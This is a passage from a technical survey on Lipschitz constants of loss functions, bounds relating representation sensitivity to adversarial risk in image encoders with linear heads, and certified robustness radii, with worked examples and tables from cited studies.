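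A constant can also be larger because it covers changes in the label as well as the scores. *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming* (2018) uses constants of this kind. For the absolute error over K outputs, including the label doubles the constant in the ∞-norm from K to 2K. For the hinge loss, the constant grows with the range of the scores, because the label multiplies the score and so a change in the label has more effect when the score is large. These larger constants are unnecessary here because an adversarial perturbation does not change the label.

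### Losses with no global constant

The slope of the squared error (s − y)² is 2(s − y), which grows without limit, so the loss has no global Lipschitz constant. If both s and y lie between −U and U, the loss has a constant of 4U on that range, but U can be very large for a deep network. *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming* bounds the outputs of a network of depth k and width w by 1 + w + … + w^k, which is 1,111 for a width of 10 and a depth of 3. With targets between −1 and 1, the constant for the squared error would then be 2,224. The Huber loss keeps its slope bounded by switching to a straight line once the error reaches κ.

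Nern and colleagues say their theorem covers mean squared error (MSE) with a constant of 1, but the formula they label "MSE" is ‖f(x) − y‖₂, which has no square. Their result is correct for this formula but not for the usual MSE. If a prediction goes from 10 units off to 11, the unsquared error rises by 1 and the squared error by 21.

Cross-entropy has no Lipschitz constant either as a function of the probabilities instead of the scores. The slope of −ln p is −1/p, which is unbounded near zero. When the probability of the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the loss rises by 2.3, about 256 times the change in probability. Softmax cancels this steepness. The derivative of p_y with respect to the correct class's score is p_y(1 − p_y), and multiplying it by 1/p_y leaves 1 − p_y, which is less than 1. Multiplying separate bounds for the softmax and the logarithm would therefore give no bound,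 even though the two together have a constant of √2.

Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps when the predicted class changes from right to wrong.

The usual replacement is the ramp loss, which is a function of the margin. It is 1 when the margin is negative, 0 when the margin is above a chosen γ, and a straight line of slope −1/γ in between. The gradient of the margin has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere, so its length is √2 and the ramp loss has a constant of √2/γ in the 2-norm. Gonon and colleagues use 2/γ, relying on an earlier result that the margin has a constant of at most 2.

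The ramp loss is never lower than the zero-one loss, so a bound on it is also a bound on the error rate:

error rate under attack ≤ clean ramp risk + (√2/γ) · L(W) · representation sensitivity

where L(W) is the head's spectral norm. The clean ramp risk is in turn at most the share of inputs with a margin of γ or less. A small γ keeps this share low but makes the constant large, and a large γ does the reverse. For standard ResNets (a common type of image network) trained on ImageNet, Gonon and colleagues found that the largest margins on the training images were about 30. If γ is larger than that, every image counts as having too small a margin and the bound is useless.

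In the three-class example from the previous section, the margin fell from 1.5 to 1. With γ = 2, the ramp loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The score change has length 0.412, so the bound on this rise is 0.29, close to the actual 0.25.

### How temperature changes the constant

Many models multiply their scores by a temperature τ before applying the loss. This turns a score change of length r into one of length τr, so a loss constant of C becomes τC. For cross-entropy in the 2-norm, the constant is √2 τ. Some papers divide by a temperature instead, so a temperature of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to τ = 10 here.

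So we can't judge robustness from a loss constant alone. Suppose one team multiplies every score by 10 inside the loss, and another makes every weight in the head 10 times as large. Their models have the same losses on every input, but the first team will report a loss constant of 14.1 and the second 1.41. The product C · L(W) is the same for both. Similarly, Gonon and colleagues note that their bound for the ramp loss does not change if we multiply both the scores and γ by the same number.

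The product can still mislead when we compare models with different temperatures. In the three-class example, raising τ from 1 to 2 doubles the bound computed from the score change, from 0.58 to 1.17. But the actual increase in the loss shrinks from 0.117 to 0.079, because the classifier was right and a higher temperature makes it more confident. The constant comes from the steepest part of the loss, and the higher temperature moves this example further from that part.

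### Local constants

The proof for cross-entropy also shows that the slope at any point is at most √2 (1 − p_y) in the 2-norm, which is tighter than the global constant √2. The loss is nearly flat around confident correct predictions and steep around confident mistakes. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the slope is at most 0.014, a hundredth of the global constant. If that probability is 0.01, the slope is at least 0.99.

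To use this in a bound, we need the largest slope anywhere the scores might go, because the loss gets steeper as the prediction gets worse. In the three-class example, the largest slope along the straight line between the two score vectors is 0.387. Multiplying this by the length of the score change gives a bound of 0.16, compared with 0.58 from the global constant and a true change of 0.117. But this calculation requires both score vectors, and with both we could compute the two losses directly. If we know only the starting scores and the length of the change, we need the largest slope in a ball of radius 0.412 around the start. That slope is about 0.41, which gives a slightly looser bound of 0.17.

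The local slope also helps with a weakness of the additive bound, which allows a huge relative increase when the clean loss is small. Since p_y = e^(−ℓ), the slope is at most √2 (1 − e^(−ℓ)), which is never more than √2 ℓ. A loss whose slope is at most proportional to its own value can grow at most exponentially, so a score change v gives

ℓ(s + v, y) ≤ ℓ(s, y) · e^(√2 ‖v‖₂)

For the classifier in the previous section with a clean loss of 0.01, the additive bound allowed a loss of up to 0.73. The exponential bound limits it to about 0.021, roughly double the clean loss. The exponential bound grows quickly for large score changes, so the additive bound is tighter there.

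### The softmax constant and a second-order bound

We can also bound how quickly the gradient changes. The gradient of cross-entropy is p − e_y and the label is fixed, so the gradient changes exactly as much as the softmax probabilities do. We therefore need to bound how far the probabilities can move when the scores move by a given distance.

For years, many papers used a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax in the 2-norm, and at least one gave 1/4. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the constant is 1/2 in the 2-norm and in every other norm of the same family. The matrix of partial derivatives of softmax has entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Ignoring signs, row i adds up to

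pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ Σ over j ≠ i of pⱼ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/2

The largest row sum is the most the matrix can stretch a vector in the ∞-norm, and the largest column sum is the most it can stretch one in the 1-norm. The matrix is symmetric, so the two sums are equal, and both are at most 1/2. Nair then uses an interpolation inequality to bound the stretch in any norm between these two by a weighted geometric mean of the two sums, which is also at most 1/2.

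No constant smaller than 1/2 works for softmax. When two classes each have a probability close to one half, raising one score and lowering the other by the same small amount changes the probabilities by nearly half as much. Nair gives an example with ten classes where the ratio is 0.49999995. No single entry of the matrix of derivatives exceeds 1/4, but the matrix can stretch a vector by a larger factor. Luo and colleagues also obtain 1/2 for softmax, and they correct the constant for the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), from the value of 1 reported in some earlier work to 1/4.

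The constant of 1/2 leads to a second-order bound on the loss. For a score change v, we can write the change in loss as the starting slope's contribution plus a correction:

ℓ(s + v, y) − ℓ(s, y) = ∇ℓ(s) · v + ∫₀¹ (∇ℓ(s + tv) − ∇ℓ(s)) · v dt

After a fraction t of the move, the gradient has changed by at most t‖v‖₂/2, so the integrand is at most t‖v‖₂²/2. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

ℓ(s + v, y) − ℓ(s, y) ≤ ∇ℓ(s) · v + ¼ ‖v‖₂²

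In the three-class example, the gradient at the start is (−0.194, 0.180, 0.015) and the score change is (−0.2, 0.3, 0.2). The first-order term is 0.096 and the quadratic term is 0.0425, so the loss increases by at most 0.138. With the older softmax constant of 1, the quadratic term would be twice as large and the bound would be 0.181. Because cross-entropy is convex, the first-order term is also a lower bound on the change. The actual change is 0.117, which lies between 0.096 and 0.138.

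If we know only the length of the score change, we can replace the first-order term by the length of the gradient times the length of v. These are the results for the example:

| Bound | Information about the score change | Limit on the rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Global constant | length | 0.58 |
| Exponential bound | length | 0.17 |
| Local constant in a ball | length | 0.17 |
| Second-order bound | length | 0.15 |
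| Local constant along the line | length and direction | 0.16 |
| Second-order bound | length and direction | 0.138 |

Every bound except the one from the global constant also uses the starting scores, which require only one run of the model on the clean input. If we know only that the representation moved by 0.361, the score change for this head could have a length of up to 0.51. The second-order bound is then 0.20, and the global constant gives a bound of 0.72.

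The second-order bound has a quadratic term, while the global bound grows only linearly, so the second-order bound eventually becomes larger as the score change grows. If the initial gradient has length G, this happens once the score change is longer than 4(√2 − G), which is about 4.6 in the example. With a temperature τ, the quadratic term becomes τ²‖v‖₂²/4, so the threshold is lower.

For adversarial risk, let d(x) be the furthest that a permitted perturbation can move the representation of x, and let G(x) be the length of the loss gradient at the clean scores. Averaging the length-only version over the data gives

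R_adv(f) − R(f) ≤ L(W) · E[ G(x) d(x) ] + ¼ L(W)² · E[ d(x)² ]

This bound gives little weight to inputs that the classifier confidently gets right, as long as their representations don't move far. But G(x), unlike the representation sensitivity, depends on the labels and the head, so computing the bound requires first choosing a task and training a head for it.

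## How close does the bound come to the damage measured on pretrained encoders?

Nern and colleagues tested their bound on two encoders that other researchers had made more robust by adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed to raise the loss. One encoder has about 46 million parameters and was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in 100 classes. The other has about 66 million and was trained on the much larger ImageNet. The team froze each encoder and trained a new linear head (linear probing) for each of three tasks: CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets).

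They then ran two attacks on the test images, one searching for the perturbation that raised the cross-entropy most and the other for the perturbation that moved the representation furthest. Both used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the chosen quantity and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the permitted range. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder or 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so the attacks on the two encoders differed in strength. The second limit is smaller because enlarging a CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST picture to 256×256 turns each original pixel into a block of identical ones, which gives an attacker many more values to change.

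### The measured gap

The normalized rise is the measured rise in loss divided by C · L(W), where C is 2 and L(W) is the length of the head's longest row. If the bound is correct, the normalized rise cannot exceed the representation sensitivity. The last column is the sensitivity divided by the normalized rise, computed before rounding, and shows how many times larger the bound is than the measured rise.

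| Encoder | Task | Rise in loss | Longest row | Normalized rise | Sensitivity | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 4.4 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 4.6 | 0.09 | 2.11 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.47 | 3.1 | 0.08 | 1.05 | 14 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 1.9 | 1.11 | 15.7 | 14 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 9.40 | 2.0 | 2.33 | 53.2 | 23 |
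| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 2.75 | 55 |

The bound held in all six cases, but it was 12 to 55 times the measured damage, which is too loose to guarantee anything useful. With the CIFAR-100 encoder, the loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.82 to 1.55, while the bound allows it to reach about 9.4, far above the 2.30 of a classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability.

Still, the bound is much tighter here than for Lin and Sun's quantized language models, probably in part because an attack raises the loss on every input, so there are no decreases to offset the increases.

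The slack is largest for the ImageNet encoder on Intel Image, where the attack did little harm. Most predictions there stayed correct, and cross-entropy is nearly flat around confident correct predictions. But a flat loss can't explain the slack of 23 on Fashion-MNIST, where every prediction was wrong under attack and the average loss reached 9.76. Most of that slack must arise because the perturbation that moves the representation furthest need not move it in a direction that makes the head's answer worse.

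The bound was also loose in a regression experiment. Nern and colleagues trained small encoders on dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes, and fitted heads to predict each shape's scale, orientation and position. The loss in their formula is the unsquared error, which for a single output has a slope of 1 or −1 almost everywhere and so has no flat region. The bound was still 7 to 20 times the measured damage for an encoder with ordinary training, and roughly 23 to 115 times for one with adversarial training, although adversarial training reduced the sensitivity about tenfold, from 23.8 to 2.29.

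PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so it can underestimate all of these sensitivities, and the bounds computed from them are not certificates. Nern and colleagues chose 20 steps of a fixed relative size because these settings gave the highest sensitivities, but a better attack could give higher ones. The measured damage also comes from an attack and may be too low, so the gap between the bound and the damage could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

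### The effect of a smaller head

Since the bound is proportional to the size of the head's weights, smaller weights should reduce the rise in loss. Nern and colleagues retrained all six heads with a penalty on large weights. For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the longest row of the head's weight matrix shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The rise in loss also shrank in four other cases and stayed at 0.14 for the ImageNet encoder on Intel Image.

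Their published normalized rise of 0.81 for the ImageNet encoder on CIFAR-10 is wrong. Their inputs, a rise of 3.57 and a longest row of 1.4, give 3.57/(2 × 1.4), or about 1.28. With this correction, the slack is 9 to 47, and the normalized rise went up in all six cases, so the penalty reduced the bound proportionally more than it reduced the damage.

This is weak evidence that the penalty makes a classifier more robust. Shrinking the head also shrinks every score, which can reduce an attack's effect on the loss without changing any prediction. The comparison covers losses but not accuracy, so it can't distinguish smaller scores from greater robustness.

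### Sensitivity as a warning sign

The representation sensitivity, which needs no labels or head, is more useful as a diagnostic than as a bound. For the ImageNet encoder, it gave a clear warning:

| Images | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

The encoder's sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet, which it was trained on, and about 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. High clean accuracy did not indicate robustness, since accuracy was highest on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded on most images.

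Smaller differences in sensitivity are less informative about robustness. The CIFAR-100 encoder was about twice as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST (2.11) as on CIFAR-10 (0.98), but it kept 67% of its clean accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST and only 60% on CIFAR-10. When Nern and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 128×128 instead of 256×256 for the ImageNet encoder, accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 57%, but sensitivity fell only from 15.7 to 12.7.

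Sensitivity predicted accuracy under attack better when the task stayed the same and only the image quality changed. Nern and colleagues added noise or blur to CIFAR-100 images at three strengths each and trained a new head for each version. The strongest blur raised the sensitivity from 0.84 to 1.20 and reduced accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 35.5%, while clean accuracy fell by less than four points. Across the original and the six altered versions, the ranking by sensitivity is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy under attack.

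Raw sensitivity can't be used to compare encoders, because rescaling a representation changes its sensitivity even when the head is rescaled to compensate. To compare encoders fairly, we need to either multiply the sensitivity by L(W), which requires a head, or scale the representations to a standard length.

### What happens after fine-tuning?

Many teams don't freeze the encoder. They fine-tune it, which means that they continue training all its layers on the new task. Nern and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning, and with a mixed procedure that trains the head first and then all the layers. Each entry in the last three columns gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack, in percent:

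| Encoder | Task | Sensitivity before tuning | Head only | All layers | Head, then all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40 | 95 / 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
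| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

Fine-tuning improved clean accuracy every time, but it removed most of the CIFAR-100 encoder's robustness on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image. It made the ImageNet encoder more robust, and accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST rose from 0% to 63.5% or 73.9%. The sensitivity measured before tuning no longer predicts the outcome, because fine-tuning changes the encoder. After full fine-tuning, the CIFAR-100 encoder's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 had risen from 0.98 to 8.93, and the ImageNet encoder's sensitivity on Fashion-MNIST had fallen from 53.2 to 9.0. Nern and colleagues suggest that high sensitivity before tuning may be a sign that fine-tuning is worth trying, though they have only a few cases to support this.

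The bound still applies to a fine-tuned model if we measure the sensitivity again, and it can be much tighter. For the fully fine-tuned CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the longest row is 1.31, so the bound on the rise in loss is 2 × 1.31 × 8.93, or 23.4. This is only 2.7 times the measured rise of 8.7. The attack had made nearly all the predictions wrong, many of them confidently, and cross-entropy is steepest for confident mistakes.

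Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, found a similar break with eight encoders that had no adversarial training. Seven were self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels. The researchers compared the share of accuracy each encoder lost under attack on ImageNet with the share it lost on other datasets. With linear heads, the correlation was 0.94. After fine-tuning, the rank correlation fell to 0.12 for attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, but stayed at 0.88 for universal attacks, which add one fixed pattern to every image. Eight encoders are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but a gap this wide is probably real.

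Fine-tuning made these encoders more robust on average, reducing the share of accuracy lost to per-image attacks from 60% to 49%. This fits the table above, because fine-tuning did the most harm to robustness gained from adversarial training, and these encoders had not been adversarially trained.

To study the head's part in the damage, Çağatan and colleagues also divided the average movement of the scores by the average movement of the representation under a one-step attack on ImageNet. This ratio can never exceed the head's spectral norm. It predicted the damage poorly, since it was 7.7 for the SimCLR encoder, which lost 65% of its accuracy, and 12.5 for BYOL, which lost 47%. A similar ratio for changes in direction, which a bound built only from lengths leaves out, predicted the damage better. For linear heads, it explained 56% to 85% of the variation in lost accuracy, depending on the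 dataset.

### Measurements on newer encoders

DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised encoders from Meta that many teams use without further training. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, 2024) attacked them in the same two ways as Nern and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A DINOv2 encoder with a linear head classified 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy fell to 4% when the attack maximized the movement of the representation and to 0% when it maximized the loss.

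They then fine-tuned a DINO encoder with DeACL, a method that keeps the representations of clean images close to the original ones and pulls the representations of perturbed images toward the clean ones. The results, in percent of images classified correctly, were very different for the two attacks:

| Task | Clean images | Attack on the representation | Attack on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91 | 73 | 2 |
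| CIFAR-100 | 72 | 55 | 3 |
| STL10 | 97 | 83 | 23 |

The same happened when the task was to label every pixel or to estimate distances. This is consistent with the bound, because a smaller movement in a worse direction can do more harm. But accuracy under an attack on the representation is a poor guide to accuracy under an attack on the task. Kowalczuk and colleagues think that DeACL helped most on STL10 because its images come from ImageNet, which they had also used for the fine-tuning.

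Everyday edits also move representations. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression and blurring, to images and passed them through six encoders from the DINOv2 family and from CLIP, OpenAI's family of models that match images with text. All the representations have length 1, so distances can be compared across encoders. For each image and each kind of edit, they computed the radius r of the smallest ball that contains the representations of the original and all its edited versions. The largest distance from the original to an edited version is between r and 2r, so r is closely related to the representation sensitivity, except that the changes come from a set of edits instead of an attack.

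Neither family had the smaller radius under every corruption. For two encoders of the same size, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, while under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, and a line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half well. So the radius, which is measured without labels, can predict the accuracy lost to ordinary corruptions, at least after calibration on some labeled images.

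The bound is too loose to be useful here. CLIP can classify without a trained head by comparing an image with a text description of each class. Each score is the dot product of the image representation and a text representation of length 1, multiplied by a temperature τ. *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) shows that such a score has a Lipschitz constant of τ in the text representation. The same is true for the image representation, so every row of the head formed by the scaled text representations has length τ, and C · L(W) is 2τ. With τ = 100, for example, an average radius of 0.084 gives a bound of at least 16.8 on the rise in loss. In practice, JPEG compression reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 65.1%.

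Preprocessing can also affect how sensitive an encoder is to pixel changes. CLIP's preprocessing divides the three color channels by numbers between 0.26 and 0.28, while another common scheme divides them by 0.5. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) calculates that the smaller divisors make CLIP's worst-case bound on this sensitivity about 1.91 times as large, and offers this as an explanation for CLIP's weakness to random noise. The calculation assumes that the networks used with the two schemes have the same Lipschitz constant, which is unlikely if they were trained differently.

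### Making downstream tasks more robust

If sensitive representations cause the damage, one remedy is to train the encoder to be less sensitive. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, penalize the squared spectral norm of every layer except the head. They leave out the head because a later user will replace it. Penalizing the head can also be counterproductive. In a toy problem, penalizing all the layers mostly shrank the head and left the encoder sensitive.

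The researchers pretrained an encoder on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-10 with only tiny changes to its layers. Every version reached about 96% accuracy. Using the penalty during pretraining substantially increased the average distance to the nearest misclassified image that an attack could find. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually reduced this distance, and the best results came from penalizing only the pretraining. The same pattern appeared on datasets of dogs, flowers and indoor scenes. The gain was small for a self-supervised encoder, the case they most wanted to improve.

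*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) offers some theory on why the pretraining stage matters so much. It studies a network with one hidden layer and inputs built from a few underlying features. In this setting, ordinary pretraining can reach its lowest possible loss with an encoder that leaves every later task vulnerable. If adversarial pretraining leads each hidden unit to respond to just one feature, a head trained only on clean data is robust as well.

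The encoder's design may also matter. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 65.0% accuracy under an ∞-norm attack for AKOrN, an encoder with oscillating units, compared with 0.31% for a standard ResNet-50 after self-supervised pretraining. Standard attacks sometimes fail on unusual architectures for reasons unrelated to robustness, so attacks designed for AKOrN might lower its accuracy below 65.0%.

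Retraining a large encoder is expensive, so Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, leave it frozen and put a small network in front of it. This preprocessor compresses each image to a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. Its training includes an adversarial contrastive loss, L_con, which is low when the codes of a clean image and its perturbed copy are similar and the codes of different images are not. The theory behind it is another version of the central inequality. If codes have length 1 and the loss on the downstream task has a Lipschitz constant of A as a function of the code, then

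R_adv(f) − R(f) ≤ A √( 2 − (2/τ)( ln(N + 1) − L_con ) )

where N is the number of other images in the comparison and τ is the temperature. The square root limits how far an attack can move the code, because two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. The formula needs an extra condition, that the exponentiated similarities to the other images add up to at least N + 1. This can fail if different images have very dissimilar codes.

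The bound motivates the method but doesn't certify it. A must cover everything after the code, including the rebuilding step and the whole frozen encoder, so it is likely to be very large. In addition, the contrastive loss in the experiments acts on a separate 128-number summary of the code, not the code that the preprocessor uses to rebuild the image.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, the preprocessor raised accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack from 2.8% to 48.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.6% to 79.3%. The true robustness is probably lower than 48%, because doubling the number of steps reduced accuracy to 40.3%. Accuracy was 66.1% under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks that is normally stronger than PGD, which suggests that AutoAttack wasn't working properly on this system.

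In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) try to avoid losing clean accuracy. They report that an earlier defense, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but reduced clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their system combines two public encoders, tuned on adversarial examples, with a third encoder trained on clean local data, and uses whichever is more confident about an image. With encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy stayed at about 93% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 66.4% to 94.6% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Much of that rise probably comes from the third encoder, which was trained on the task's own images. The attacker in this work is also weaker than the one in the bound, because the attacker computes perturbations from a public encoder without knowing the downstream task.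 An attacker who knew the whole system could look for perturbations that fool all three encoders at once.

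## When does a bound on the scores guarantee that the prediction stays the same?

The exact loss on an input doesn't always determine whether the classifier got it right. Suppose a three-class classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.41, for a loss of about 0.9. The prediction is right if the other two classes have about 0.30 each but wrong if one of them has 0.55, and the loss is the same in both cases. A bound on the change in loss doesn't guarantee that the prediction stays the same, since a change of only 0.012 switched the prediction in the earlier three-class example.

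A correct prediction stays correct as long as its margin is positive. The Lipschitz constant of the scores limits how fast the margin can shrink, and dividing the margin by this limit gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change.

### The margin certificate

Suppose the scores f have a Lipschitz constant of L, with inputs and scores both in the norm with exponent m. As before, q is the exponent of the dual norm, and e_y is the one-hot vector for class y. If the classifier predicts class y, its lead over another class j is

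f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (e_y − e_j) · f(x)

A perturbation δ changes this lead by (e_y − e_j) · (f(x + δ) − f(x)). By the dual-norm inequality and the definition of L,

|change in lead| ≤ ‖e_y − e_j‖_q · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_m ≤ 2^(1/q) · L · ‖δ‖_m

The vector e_y − e_j has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. The q-th powers of the entries' sizes add up to 2, so the dual norm is 2^(1/q). At the start, class y leads every other class by at least the margin, so no class can catch up while

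‖δ‖_m < margin / (L · 2^(1/q))

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The argument also works for a wrong prediction if the margin is defined as the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives this result for the whole family of norms, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* proved it earlier for the 2-norm. Brau and colleagues state it for perturbations up to and including the certified radius, but a perturbation of exactly that length can produce a tie, so the strict inequality is safer.

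The factor 2^(1/q) is the most that the gap between the leading score and a rival can shrink when the scores change by one unit in the chosen norm. In the ∞-norm, the leading score can fall by one unit while the rival rises by one unit, so the factor is 2. In the 2-norm, the gap shrinks most when the leading score falls and the rival rises by 1/√2 each, so the factor is √2. In the 1-norm, the two movements can add up to at most one unit, so the factor is 1. The 1-norm doesn't necessarily give the largest radius, because L also depends on the norm.

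Luo and colleagues give a shorter derivation of √2, but it skips a step. They use a rule for the Lipschitz constant of two functions stacked into a vector, but the margin is their difference. Taking the difference introduces another factor of √2, so their argument as written proves only a factor of 2. The √2 bound is still correct because the pair formed by the correct class's score and the best rival score never moves further than the full score vector.

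The loss constant of cross-entropy is also 2^(1/q), and for the same reason. With p for the softmax probabilities and y for the correct class, the gradient of the loss is

p − e_y = Σ over j ≠ y of pⱼ (eⱼ − e_y)

Each difference on the right has a dual norm of 2^(1/q), and the weights pⱼ sum to less than 1, so the gradient's dual norm is at most 2^(1/q). When a single wrong class has nearly all the probability, the loss is almost exactly minus the margin, so it rises by about as much as the margin falls.

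Shrinking all the scores improves the bound on the loss but not the certified radius. For example, dividing every score by 100 divides both the margin and L by 100, so their ratio stays the same.

### Local gradients or one global constant

The first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs came from Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They did not use a Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector. Instead, for each rival class j, they bounded the gradient of the lead f_y − f_j inside a ball of radius R around the input. If G_j(R) is the largest dual norm of that gradient anywhere in the ball, the prediction cannot change within a distance of

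the smaller of R and min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j(R)

The proof uses the straight line from x to x + δ. Class j can overtake class y only if the gap between their scores closes, and that gap shrinks by at most G_j(R) per unit of distance along the line. This limit on the gradient holds only inside the ball of radius R, so the guarantee cannot exceed R. A larger ball raises this cap but may also contain steeper gradients, so Hein and Andriushchenko maximize the guarantee over R.

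For example, suppose the input is a single number t, and the predicted class leads its only rival by t² − 1. At t = 2 the lead is 3, and the nearest tie is at t = 1, a distance of 1. The steepest slope within R of the input is 2(2 + R), so the best choice of R solves 3/(4 + 2R) = R, which gives a certified radius of about 0.58. The certified radius is smaller than the true distance because the steepest slope in the interval is on the side away from the boundary. A global constant would certify nothing, because the slope of t² − 1 grows without bound.

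Hein and Andriushchenko argue that local constants suit robust classifiers especially well. An ideal robust classifier has nearly flat scores over large regions and changes sharply between them. A global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, even for an input in the middle of a flat region. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the guarantee from a global constant averaged 21% to 69% of the size of the local one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 13% to 24% on CIFAR-10, depending on the training method. However, they could compute their local bounds only for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older kind of classifier. The computation required grows rapidly with more layers, and they called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem.

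*Lipschitz-Margin Training* gives up the local constant in exchange for scale. It uses one global upper limit on L for the whole network, which takes a single calculation and then serves for every input. To find out how much this costs, the study compares four distances for a small network: the certified radius, the radius that the true global constant would give, the radius that the true local constant would give, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found. Each row below gives the ratio between one of these distances and the next:

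| Source of slack | Ordinary training | Training that enlarges certified radii |
|---|---|---|
| Computed limit on L instead of the true global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global constant instead of the local one | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local constant instead of an attack | 1.82 | 1.15 |

With ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 in the 2-norm, which guarantees that the prediction survives a change of one brightness step out of 255 in nine pixels. The attack typically needed a perturbation of length 0.97 to change the prediction, about 80 times the certified radius. Nearly all of this gap came from overestimating L, and very little from using a global constant. The ratios are only estimates, because the study approximated the true constants by the steepest gradients found. Still, they suggest that part of Hein and Andriushchenko's gain from local constants came from a tighter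 calculation, since their global figure was also a computed upper bound and not the true constant.

The other training method raised the median certified radius to 1.02, so changing the training loss can increase the certified radius more than improving the proof can.

### Giving each pair of classes its own constant

The factor √2 · L covers the worst pair of classes, even if the two classes that compete for a given input are much harder to swap. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, therefore give every pair a constant of its own. If L_yj is the Lipschitz constant of the lead f_y − f_j, the certified radius is

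min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / L_yj

In the 2-norm, L_yj is at most √2 · L, so this radius is at least as large as the one from the margin alone. Like Lin and Sun's constant for cross-entropy, it is also unaffected by anything common to all the scores.

For a linear classifier, L_yj is the dual norm of the difference between the weight rows for classes y and j. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that their guarantee then equals the true distance to the nearest decision boundary. Although a deep network is not linear in its input, its head is linear in the representation. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* uses this in a second certificate, which divides each lead by the distance between two rows of the head and by an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

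Nern and colleagues leave out the encoder's constant and compare the leads with the movement of the representation itself. Their Theorem 2 guarantees that the prediction stays the same for every permitted δ if

max over δ of ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

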